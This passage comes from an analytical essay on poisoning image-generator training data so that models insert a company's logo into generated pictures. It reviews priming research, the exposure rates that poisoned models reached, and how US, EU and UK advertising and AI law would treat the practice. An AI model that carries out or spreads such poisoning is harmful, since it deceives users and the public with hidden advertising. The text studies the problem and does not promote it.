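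This result comes from research on priming, in which a brief exposure to something changes later behaviour. Several of the best-known priming results did not hold up when other laboratories repeated the experiments. Those failures are a reason to be careful with the bottle studies and to want them replicated, though they don't by themselves show that the studies are wrong.

Two later experiments did something similar with Instagram-style pictures, with mixed results. Participants looked at the pictures and then picked an item from a display of snacks and drinks. In the first experiment, with 493 people, the researchers placed drinks subtly in the pictures, which had no detectable effect on what people chose. In the second, with 471 people, they made the drinks more prominent. More participants noticed them, and those who saw soft drinks were more likely to pick a drink instead of food. Pictures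 of water had no effect in either experiment. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that participants in both experiments tended to choose things they regularly consumed and liked, and that the researchers thought more obvious methods might be needed to overcome habit.

Noticing the drink seems to have helped here, whereas in the water study it removed the effect. But the two sets of experiments measured different things. Taking a drink instead of a snack is a bigger change than taking one brand of water instead of another, and a subtle picture may be enough only for the smaller change.

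The first Instagram experiment could also have missed a useful effect. If the researchers divided the 493 people equally among soft drinks, water and a control, each group had about 164. An experiment with groups of that size, in which about half of the people choose a drink, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 15 percentage points. It will usually miss a difference of five points, which would still be valuable to an advertiser.

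In an on-screen experiment with social media posts, incidental exposure did influence brand choice, a more encouraging result for the attacker. For products that people think about carefully before buying, brand messages from other consumers worked better than messages from the brand itself. A generated picture that someone shares for their own reasons looks much more like a message from another consumer.

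### Brands that people already know

Much of the other research involves famous brands, and some of it depends on their fame. Fitzsimons, Chartrand and Fitzsimons (2008), in *Automatic Effects of Brand Exposure on Motivated Behavior*, found that people behaved more creatively after exposure to Apple logos than after exposure to IBM logos or none. People exposed to Disney's logo behaved more honestly than those exposed to the logo of the E! television channel. Whether or not these results would replicate, they depend on associations people already have with a brand, such as Apple with creativity, which a newly invented logo would lack.

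*Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos* (Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues, 2013) found that very familiar logos, such as McDonald's, still influenced people's behaviour more than five seconds after people had barely seen them or not consciously seen them. Most researchers had expected such effects to vanish within a few hundred milliseconds. Five seconds is still very short compared with the time between seeing a picture and buying something.

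Product placement in films, television and games is better evidence that a brand in the background can benefit the company that owns it. Kristofferson and Dunn write that research generally finds benefits for brand attitudes, recall and choice, and that brands spent $20.57 billion on placement fees in 2019. The spending shows that companies expect a return, though they can be wrong.

Studies of sports sponsorship support the same conclusion. *The Influence of Billboard-Based Tobacco Prevention Posters on Memorization, Attitudes, and Craving* reviews earlier work that found that people who spent more time exposed to banners while watching a sporting event remembered the brands better and had more positive attitudes towards them. Experiments with advertisements inside video games had similar results. In the sports studies, exposure may not be the whole cause, because keen fans might both watch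 for longer and think better of their team's sponsors.

A well-known drinks company could therefore benefit more from each appearance than the new company in Jang and colleagues' scenario, because people know what the logo stands for and can find the product in any shop. But they have already seen the logo thousands of times, so a few more appearances are unlikely to make it more familiar.

### How much of this applies to generated images

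The psychological experiments control how often each person sees the stimulus, but a poisoned generator adds the logo to only some of its pictures. If it adds the logo at a rate $p$, a user has to make $k/p$ pictures on average to see it $k$ times. Jang and colleagues measured inclusion rates of 10.5% and 45%, at which a user would need about 48 and 11 pictures, respectively, to reach the five exposures in the octagon experiment, and a regular user could make that many in an afternoon.

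Someone who comes across one shared picture sees the logo once, and won't see it again unless the model becomes popular or its user posts a lot. Repeated exposure therefore falls mostly on the person who writes the prompts, who also has the most reason to look closely. A user checking whether a generated backpack came out right may wonder why it has a yellow face logo on it.

Users also choose which pictures to keep. Even at the 45% rate, at least one of four independent pictures has no logo 96% of the time, so a user who dislikes the logo can nearly always avoid sharing it. If users tend to do this, the public will see far fewer logos than the inclusion rate suggests. Users who don't care about the logo, or who think it makes the backpack look more realistic, would raise that number.

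A generated logo also changes in angle, colour and style from picture to picture and is sometimes distorted, whereas the shapes in the octagon experiment were identical each time. If the preference comes from ease of perception, this variation should weaken it.

An unknown logo has a further disadvantage, because there may be no product to choose. Liking the symbol doesn't tell a viewer what the company is called or what it sells. The number of extra purchases is roughly

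$$\Delta S = N\,c\,\Delta,$$

where $N$ is the number of people who see the logo often enough, $c$ is the share of them who later choose among products that include the brand, and $\Delta$ is the increase in their probability of choosing it. Even if the whole ten points from the octagon experiment carried over, 10,000 viewers would produce only ten extra purchases if 1% of them ever faced such a choice. The 1% is a guess, but for a new company it could easily be lower. For a brand of water in every supermarket it would be much higher.

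A new company might gain more from recognition than from liking. In experiments by de Zilva and colleagues, conscious exposure improved both recognition and liking. Someone who had seen the company's logo in a few pictures might give more attention to an ordinary advertisement that explained it. This benefit seems more realistic than a direct effect on sales, although no experiment has measured it for generated images.

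Researchers could measure this effect with a simple experiment. They would show people generated pictures, some with an invented logo, and then ask them to choose between two bottles that differ only in their logo, one with the invented logo and one with an unfamiliar logo. If exposure raised the share of people choosing the invented logo from 50% to 60%, a study with about 200 participants would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Detecting an increase to 55% with the same probability would take about 780 participants.

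### What people think when they find out

Advertising in AI output has also been studied, though in text. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked personalised product advertisements into its answers. They divided 179 people among three versions: no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements and labelled advertisements.

Participants had trouble detecting the advertisements and rated answers higher when the advertising was unlabelled. Once they learned about the advertising, they found it manipulative and intrusive, and trusted the chatbot less. The label did not work quite as intended even for those who saw it, because participants who wanted to change their privacy settings tried to do so by asking the chatbot instead of using the disclosure.

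If people can miss a recommendation in an answer they are reading, they can also miss a small logo in a picture. A logo also contains no claim about the product, so people have less reason to be suspicious. But the chatbot's advertisements were targeted at each user and named a product, which probably made them more useful than a random logo on a sleeve, so the higher ratings may not carry over to images. Users' annoyance at finding out about the advertising seems more likely to carry over, since it came from the concealment as much as from the product.

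The chatbot researchers could tell participants about the advertising, but the person who trains a poisoned image generator doesn't know about the logo and so can't tell its users. People would learn of it only when someone noticed the same logo in too many pictures, and by then the brand would be linked to the discovery. A famous company could plausibly blame the generator, since unpoisoned generators also draw famous logos, but a new company would find that much harder.

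## How advertising law treats a hidden logo

Consumer law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom generally forbids companies to disguise advertising. A logo planted in training data is disguised advertising, but the rules don't fit it well because most are written for cases in which the advertiser deals with the publisher. A planted logo reaches the public through people who don't know about it and earn nothing from it.

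Suppose a backpack maker pays a contractor to insert its new logo into a collection of travel pictures. The contractor uploads the collection under the name of an invented photography fan. A hobbyist downloads it, trains a model on it and shares the model. A blogger uses the model to illustrate posts about hiking, and some of the pictures show a backpack with the maker's logo. Neither the hobbyist nor the blogger has dealt with the company.

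### Who is responsible under US consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices. In December 2015, the agency issued its *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016), which explains when disguised advertising is deceptive. The advertisement must be likely to mislead reasonable consumers about its nature or source, though misleading a significant minority of them is enough. The false impression must also be material, meaning likely to affect what they do about the product or the advertisement. An advertisement can be deceptive even if everything it says about the product is true.

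The blogger has no duty to disclose anything. According to FTC staff guidance, the Act doesn't apply to posts by people who have no relationship with the advertiser, whatever products they show or praise. The hobbyist is in a similar position, although one could object that the company gave the hobbyist something of value, a free dataset. The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) describe a similar case, in which a shopper gets a free bag of dog food with a coupon and praises it online. The manufacturer didn't ask for reviews, so the post doesn't count as an endorsement. A dataset that anyone can download, with no request for publicity, resembles the free dog food.

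If the blogger recognised the brand and left the pictures up, there would still be no relationship to disclose. Sending the blogger a free backpack in the hope of more pictures would create one, but the duty to disclose it would depend on how the picture presents the product. The FTC's staff say that an influencer who wears a sponsor's dress in a restaurant photo, without tagging the brand, probably doesn't need to disclose the sponsorship. A small logo on a backpack in a landscape is much like the untagged dress.

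The backpack maker isn't protected just because the people who publish the pictures are innocent. Under the FTC's Guides, an advertiser may be liable for a deceptive endorsement even when the endorser is not. In one of the agency's examples, a drug company shows a dermatologist a favourable study of an acne treatment but withholds a larger, better one that found no significant improvement. The dermatologist then calls the product clinically proven. The company is liable for that claim, but the dermatologist, who had no reason to doubt it, is not. The FTC has also acted against marketers who forged email headers to make their messages seem to come from a well-known bank. The contractor in the backpack example could also be liable, as an intermediary that knew about the deception.

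### What the deception consists of

It is harder to say what false belief the logo gives the blogger's readers. A logo on a backpack doesn't tell them that it is waterproof or that the blogger likes it. The FTC says in a footnote to its 2015 statement that paid product placement in entertainment is unlikely to be material unless it communicates an objective claim about the product. If the placement makes no claim, hiding the payment can't make viewers more likely to believe one. The backpack maker could make the same argument about its logo.

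That argument has two weaknesses. First, the FTC assumes that hidden sponsorship works by making a claim more credible, but the bottled-water experiments suggest that a brand can also influence people who don't notice it. If a planted logo did the same, which is doubtful for an unknown brand, telling people about it could change their choices even though it makes no claim. Second, the exception concerns a programme that agreed to show the product. The FTC reasons that viewers are unlikely to care whether a product appears because of a payment or because of the writer's creative judgement, but neither the hobbyist nor the blogger made any judgement about the logo.

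A case about the uploaded dataset looks more promising than one about the published pictures. The FTC has long objected to what it calls misleading door openers. In a 1976 case, an encyclopedia company's salespeople claimed to be conducting surveys for advertising research or delivering gifts. The Commission ordered the company to have them show a card stating the purpose of the visit before entering a home. Under this principle, using deception to make first contact may break the law even if the customer learns the truth before buying.

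The dataset is also a gift with a hidden commercial purpose. Few people would train on it if its page said that a company had put its logo into a quarter of the pictures, so the concealment affects what the hobbyist does. The FTC treats a false impression as material if it leads people to interact with advertising they would otherwise have avoided, so the agency wouldn't need to show that anyone bought a backpack. The comparison with the encyclopedia salespeople isn't perfect, because they wanted to sell to the people they deceived, while the backpack maker mainly wants the hobbyist to spread its logo. None of the cases in the FTC's statement has quite this form.

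The FTC could also call the poisoning unfair instead of deceptive. It would then have to show a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The hobbyist could hardly have avoided the logo, but the injury is modest, mostly wasted training time and the work of cleaning the dataset.

Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, has insisted on proof of substantial injury. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC* that Ferguson dissented when the agency penalised Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. He objected to punishing a company for making a tool that other people might use deceptively. That objection would help the hobbyist, whose model is a general-purpose tool, more than the backpack maker, which planned the deception itself.

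The FTC usually concentrates on advertisers and their ad agencies. It can seek orders that make them repay consumers and follow specific requirements in future. Repayment would be an awkward remedy here, because readers who saw the logo paid nothing for it and the hobbyist got the dataset for free. The FTC would also have to prove who planted the logo. An invoice from the contractor would be much better evidence than the pictures alone, because the company could claim the logo appeared in them by accident.

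### European and British consumer law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to traders, which include businesses and anyone acting on their behalf. It covers anything they do that is directly connected with promoting a product to consumers, which is broad enough to include inserting a logo into a dataset. The backpack maker and its contractor are traders, but the hobbyist, who acts for pleasure, is not. A blogger who earns money from the blog may be a trader in other respects but isn't promoting backpacks on the maker's behalf.

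Under Article 7 of the directive, hiding the commercial intent of a practice is a misleading omission unless the intent is already apparent from the context. It only breaks the law if it is likely to make the average consumer make a purchasing decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The planted logo easily meets the first condition, but its effect on purchases is much less certain because there is little evidence that a glimpse of an unknown logo changes what people buy.

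An annex to the directive lists practices that are always unfair, so an authority doesn't have to prove any effect on consumers. One is using editorial content in the media to promote a product when a trader has paid for the promotion and the content doesn't make that clear. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Peek & Cloppenburg* (2021) that the payment need not be money. The case was about a fashion magazine that had promoted a clothing retailer's shopping event. Letting the magazine use the retailer's photographs for free could count as payment, as long as there was a definite link between the payment and the publication.

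The backpack maker also supplied pictures for free, but to people who train models. The blogger received none of them and agreed to nothing, so the free pictures have no definite link to the hiking posts. The company paid its contractor, and a regulator could argue that the payment was for the promotion. But the court looked at consideration for publishing the content, and the contractor published only the dataset.

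The list also bars traders from posing as consumers or falsely creating the impression that they are acting outside their business, which fits this case better. The contractor did this by posing as a photography fan when uploading the dataset. If the hobbyist counts as a consumer and the upload counts as part of promoting the backpacks, the disguise is unfair whether or not the logo leads to any sales. As in the United States, the dataset is easier to challenge than the published picture. An attacker could avoid this rule by uploading the dataset under the company's name without mentioning the logo, but the commercial intent would still be hidden.

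The United Kingdom has kept much the same rules since leaving the EU. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the earlier regulations on unfair practices in April 2025, but it still bans undisclosed paid editorial content and traders posing as consumers. The main change is that the Competition and Markets Authority can now decide for itself that a company has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, without first going to court. The backpack maker therefore faces similar legal questions in the UK and the EU, but the British regulator could act more directly.

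### Broadcasting and subliminal advertising

Broadcasting rules apply to publishers more directly than general consumer law does, but they usually depend on payment. In the United States, 47 U.S.C. 317 requires a station to identify the sponsor when it receives money, services or anything else of value to broadcast material. A related section requires anyone who pays or accepts payment for including material in a programme to report the payment, so that the station can make the announcement. The station must use reasonable diligence to get this information from its employees and the people it deals with directly.

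If a television station showed one of the blogger's pictures, it would have no sponsorship to announce, and asking the blogger would reveal none, because nobody paid the station or the blogger. But if the backpack maker paid the station's art director to use the poisoned model, the maker and the art director would both have to report the payment, and the station would have to tell its viewers.

The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive also defines product placement as something done in return for payment or similar consideration. It allows placement in most programmes but not in news, consumer affairs, religious or children's programmes. The placement must not give the product undue prominence, and viewers generally have to be told about it at the start and end of the programme. The directive covers moving images, so the pictures on the hiking blog fall outside it. Even if the blogger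 made a video from them, the logo would not legally count as product placement, because the blogger received nothing for including it.

The directive separately bans surreptitious advertising and subliminal techniques. Advertising is surreptitious only if the media service intends the brand's appearance as advertising, which it can't do if it is unaware of the sponsorship. The ban on subliminal techniques applies only to commercial communications, which involve either payment or self-promotion. The logo on the backpack also isn't subliminal, because it is clearly visible even if few viewers pay attention to it. The faint logos that Sun and colleagues hid in plain backgrounds are closer to subliminal advertising, but they have little effect until an editing program draws them visibly.

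British law describes the prohibited techniques more broadly. Under section 319 of the Communications Act 2003, broadcasters may not exploit the possibility of influencing people's minds without their being fully aware of it. A visible logo that viewers don't consciously notice could arguably fall under this description. But the rule limits what broadcasters do, and a broadcaster that unknowingly shows a planted logo isn't exploiting anything. British television marks ordinary product placement with a standard on-screen symbol, the letter P, which a broadcaster can only show if it knows about the arrangement.

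Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, also bans subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban covers selling, supplying or using an AI system that materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Buying one backpack instead of another wouldn't normally meet that requirement. The ban is also hard to apply to the backpack maker because it supplied a dataset, not an AI system. Distributing a poisoned model would remove that difficulty, but the harm requirement would remain. A planted hate symbol, or a logo that steered people towards a dangerous product, might meet the harm requirement.

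Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of image generators to mark their output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The original text set a starting date of 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to comply. Whichever date applies, the mark only shows that a picture came from a machine, so a correctly marked picture could still contain an advertisement that neither its maker nor its readers knew about.

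Article 15 of the AI Act explicitly requires developers to protect high-risk systems against data poisoning where appropriate. These include certain AI systems used in areas such as employment and credit, but not ordinary image generators.

### How far the comparison with product placement goes

The image editing behind a planted logo is similar to virtual product placement, a lawful practice in which an advertiser pays to have a product added to a picture or film after it was made. Alam and colleagues demonstrated this by adding an Amazon Echo Dot speaker to pictures of rooms. Their program finds a flat surface, such as a kitchen countertop, and a diffusion model that has learned the product from five photographs draws it there. Other models then check whether the product is present, well drawn and a sensible size. If the picture fails a check, the program tries again, up to ten times. Using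 only the check for presence reduced the share of pictures without the speaker from 28% to 6%.

The more recent *Toward Intelligent Scene Augmentation for Context-Aware Object Placement and Sponsor-Logo Integration* (Saraswat, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that finds a sponsor's type of product in a picture and puts the sponsor's logo on it, replacing any other company's logo already there. The program detected sponsors' products with 82% accuracy, and people rated the realism of the logos at 3.7 out of 5.

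Product placement is similar enough to Jang and colleagues' method that banning the editing technique would make little sense. The viewer's experience can also be the same, since both put a brand on an ordinary object and make no claim about its quality. The main differences are in the advertiser's relationship with the person whose picture it is. A film producer knows about a placement and gets something in return for accepting it. The producer can reject an unsuitable brand, choose the scene, tell the audience and remove the product if the deal goes wrong. The hobbyist and the blogger can do none of this until they discover the logo.

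The lack of control also affects where the brand appears. Saraswat and colleagues labelled the scenes in their dataset that contained alcohol or children, and a company could use those labels to keep a sponsor out of unsuitable pictures. A poisoned generator has no such safeguard. If someone used it to illustrate a children's story, a drinks company's logo might appear on a lunchbox. European broadcasting law bans paid placement in children's programmes, but that ban would not apply here because no one would have paid for the placement.

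Even an advertiser willing to disclose the placement would struggle to label the resulting images. In ordinary virtual placement, the advertiser knows which film or picture contains its product, but the backpack maker doesn't know who has trained on its dataset, what prompts people have typed or which pictures they have posted. The only practical place for a disclosure is the dataset's page, before anyone trains on it. The hobbyist would learn about the placement from a prominent notice there, but the blogger's readers would learn about it only if both the hobbyist and the blogger passed it on.

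A company could do this openly by offering a good dataset for free in return for exposure. The hobbyist could then accept the logo knowingly and mention it on the model's page. That would be much closer to product placement, and it would shift some of the responsibility to the hobbyist. Under the FTC's guidance, someone who receives free products with the expectation of promoting them is subject to the FTC Act, so the hobbyist might have to disclose the deal. A hobbyist who downloads a poisoned dataset has less responsibility because the company hid the poisoning.

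Trade mark law doesn't fill the gap when the logo is the backpack maker's own, because the company wants its mark to appear. Getty, by contrast, could complain about its watermark in generated pictures because it had not agreed to that use.

### Advertising in AI assistants and image tools

AI companies have begun to sell advertising, but they mostly keep it separate from what the model generates. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, reviewed the official documentation of six services as of May 2026. ChatGPT showed some users of its free and cheaper versions labelled advertisements below its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot also put them below the answer. Google placed them above, below or, in some countries, within its AI-written search summaries. Perplexity let people buy products but said companies couldn't pay to appear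 among the related products. Meta offered help with shopping and disclosed no paid placement in its assistant's answers. Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising, including unrequested product placement.

The survey records no service that sells space inside generated pictures. A company that started doing so would have a much clearer duty to disclose than the hobbyist, because it would know about the brand and receive the money. FTC staff wrote in a May 2023 post that generative AI output should make clear what is organic and what is paid. The FTC also considers undisclosed paid search results deceptive, because people use a search engine to get relevant results. People likewise use an image generator to get what their prompt describes, so paid search seems a better comparison than a film, though the company might argue that a background logo is ordinary product placement, which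 needs no disclosure under the FTC Act.

A newer FTC proposal, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), takes a similar position. It was open for public comment until 31 July 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC believes a company may deceive its users if it intentionally designs an AI system to pursue undisclosed aims that differ from what they reasonably expect. A notice buried in the terms of service would not be enough to change those expectations.

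In the proposal, the FTC is mainly concerned with political issues, citing ideological aims and the effect of state laws such as Colorado's, and says little that bears directly on logos. Its reasoning would still fit a generator whose owner secretly sold placements, but not the hobbyist, who didn't design the model to show a logo. The agency also treats errors that result from technical limitations as generally less of a concern, and the stray logo looks like such an error from the hobbyist's side.

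### Proposals for tracing commercial influence

Qiu and Mei describe four kinds of commercial influence, the most visible of which is a branded object in a generated scene. The other three are presenting a whole category of products favourably, steering people towards certain actions, and gradually shaping their preferences. Qiu and Mei recommend disclosure when an advertiser pays the AI service, but treat manipulation by an outsider without the service's cooperation as a security problem. The planted logo is outside manipulation, although its purpose is to advertise, so a service that promises to carry no advertising can't guarantee that its pictures contain none.

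They define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

$$P(x\mid do(\pi),u,c)-P(x\mid do(\varnothing),u,c).$$

Here $x$ is the promoted product, $u$ is the user's preferences, and $c$ is the context, such as the prompt. $do(\pi)$ means that someone has intervened in the system, and $do(\varnothing)$ means that nobody has. The second probability is close to zero for an invented logo but can be high for a famous brand. If poisoning raised the market leader's rate on cola cans from 41% to 60%, as in the earlier example, the influence would be 19 percentage points.

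This creates a problem for any rule that requires a label on each advertisement. If the poisoning only added logos, it would have caused the logo in about 32% of the pictures that had one (19 out of 60). The other 68% would have had the logo anyway. Nobody could tell from a single picture whether poisoning had caused its logo, so labelling every branded picture as an advertisement would be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

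Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, propose design rules for services that include advertising in their output. They give the example of an interior designer who uses an image generator to redesign a room and unknowingly gets a particular company's furniture. One of their rules is that advertising must not make the output much less useful:

$$U(y^{\text{with ad}})\ge \alpha\,U(y^{\text{without ad}}),$$

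where $U$ measures usefulness and $\alpha$ is a number up to 1. If $U$ is the average match between picture and prompt, Jang and colleagues' poisoned Midjourney model passes easily, since it scored almost the same as the clean one. A planted logo can therefore meet a sensible standard of quality while violating the user's trust.

Another of Wu and Bao's proposed rules would reveal paid placements but not poisoning. It would require the system to record which source contributed to each part of its output. If the service fetches an advertiser's text when the user makes a request, it can mark that text as sponsored and track it into the answer. But a planted logo enters the model during training, so there is no separate advertisement to trace when the blogger types a prompt.

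Wu and Bao also suggest that users could remove advertising by making the same request under several different profiles and keeping only what the answers have in common. They assume that advertisers target different people with different products. A poisoned model doesn't target particular users, so changing the profile wouldn't affect how often the logo appears. Wu and Bao designed these methods for commercial influence that isn't built into a model's weights, but poisoning builds the logo into the weights.

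Legitimate advertising could also lead to unlabelled logos. AI companies use people's reactions to earlier answers to train later models. Wu and Bao warn that if those answers contain advertisements and nobody marks them, the new model may keep favouring the brands without any record that they were once sponsored. An image service that sold background logos could have the same problem if it trained its next generator on the resulting pictures. Even if the company had labelled every advertisement correctly, the new model could keep drawing the logos without labels after the contracts ended.
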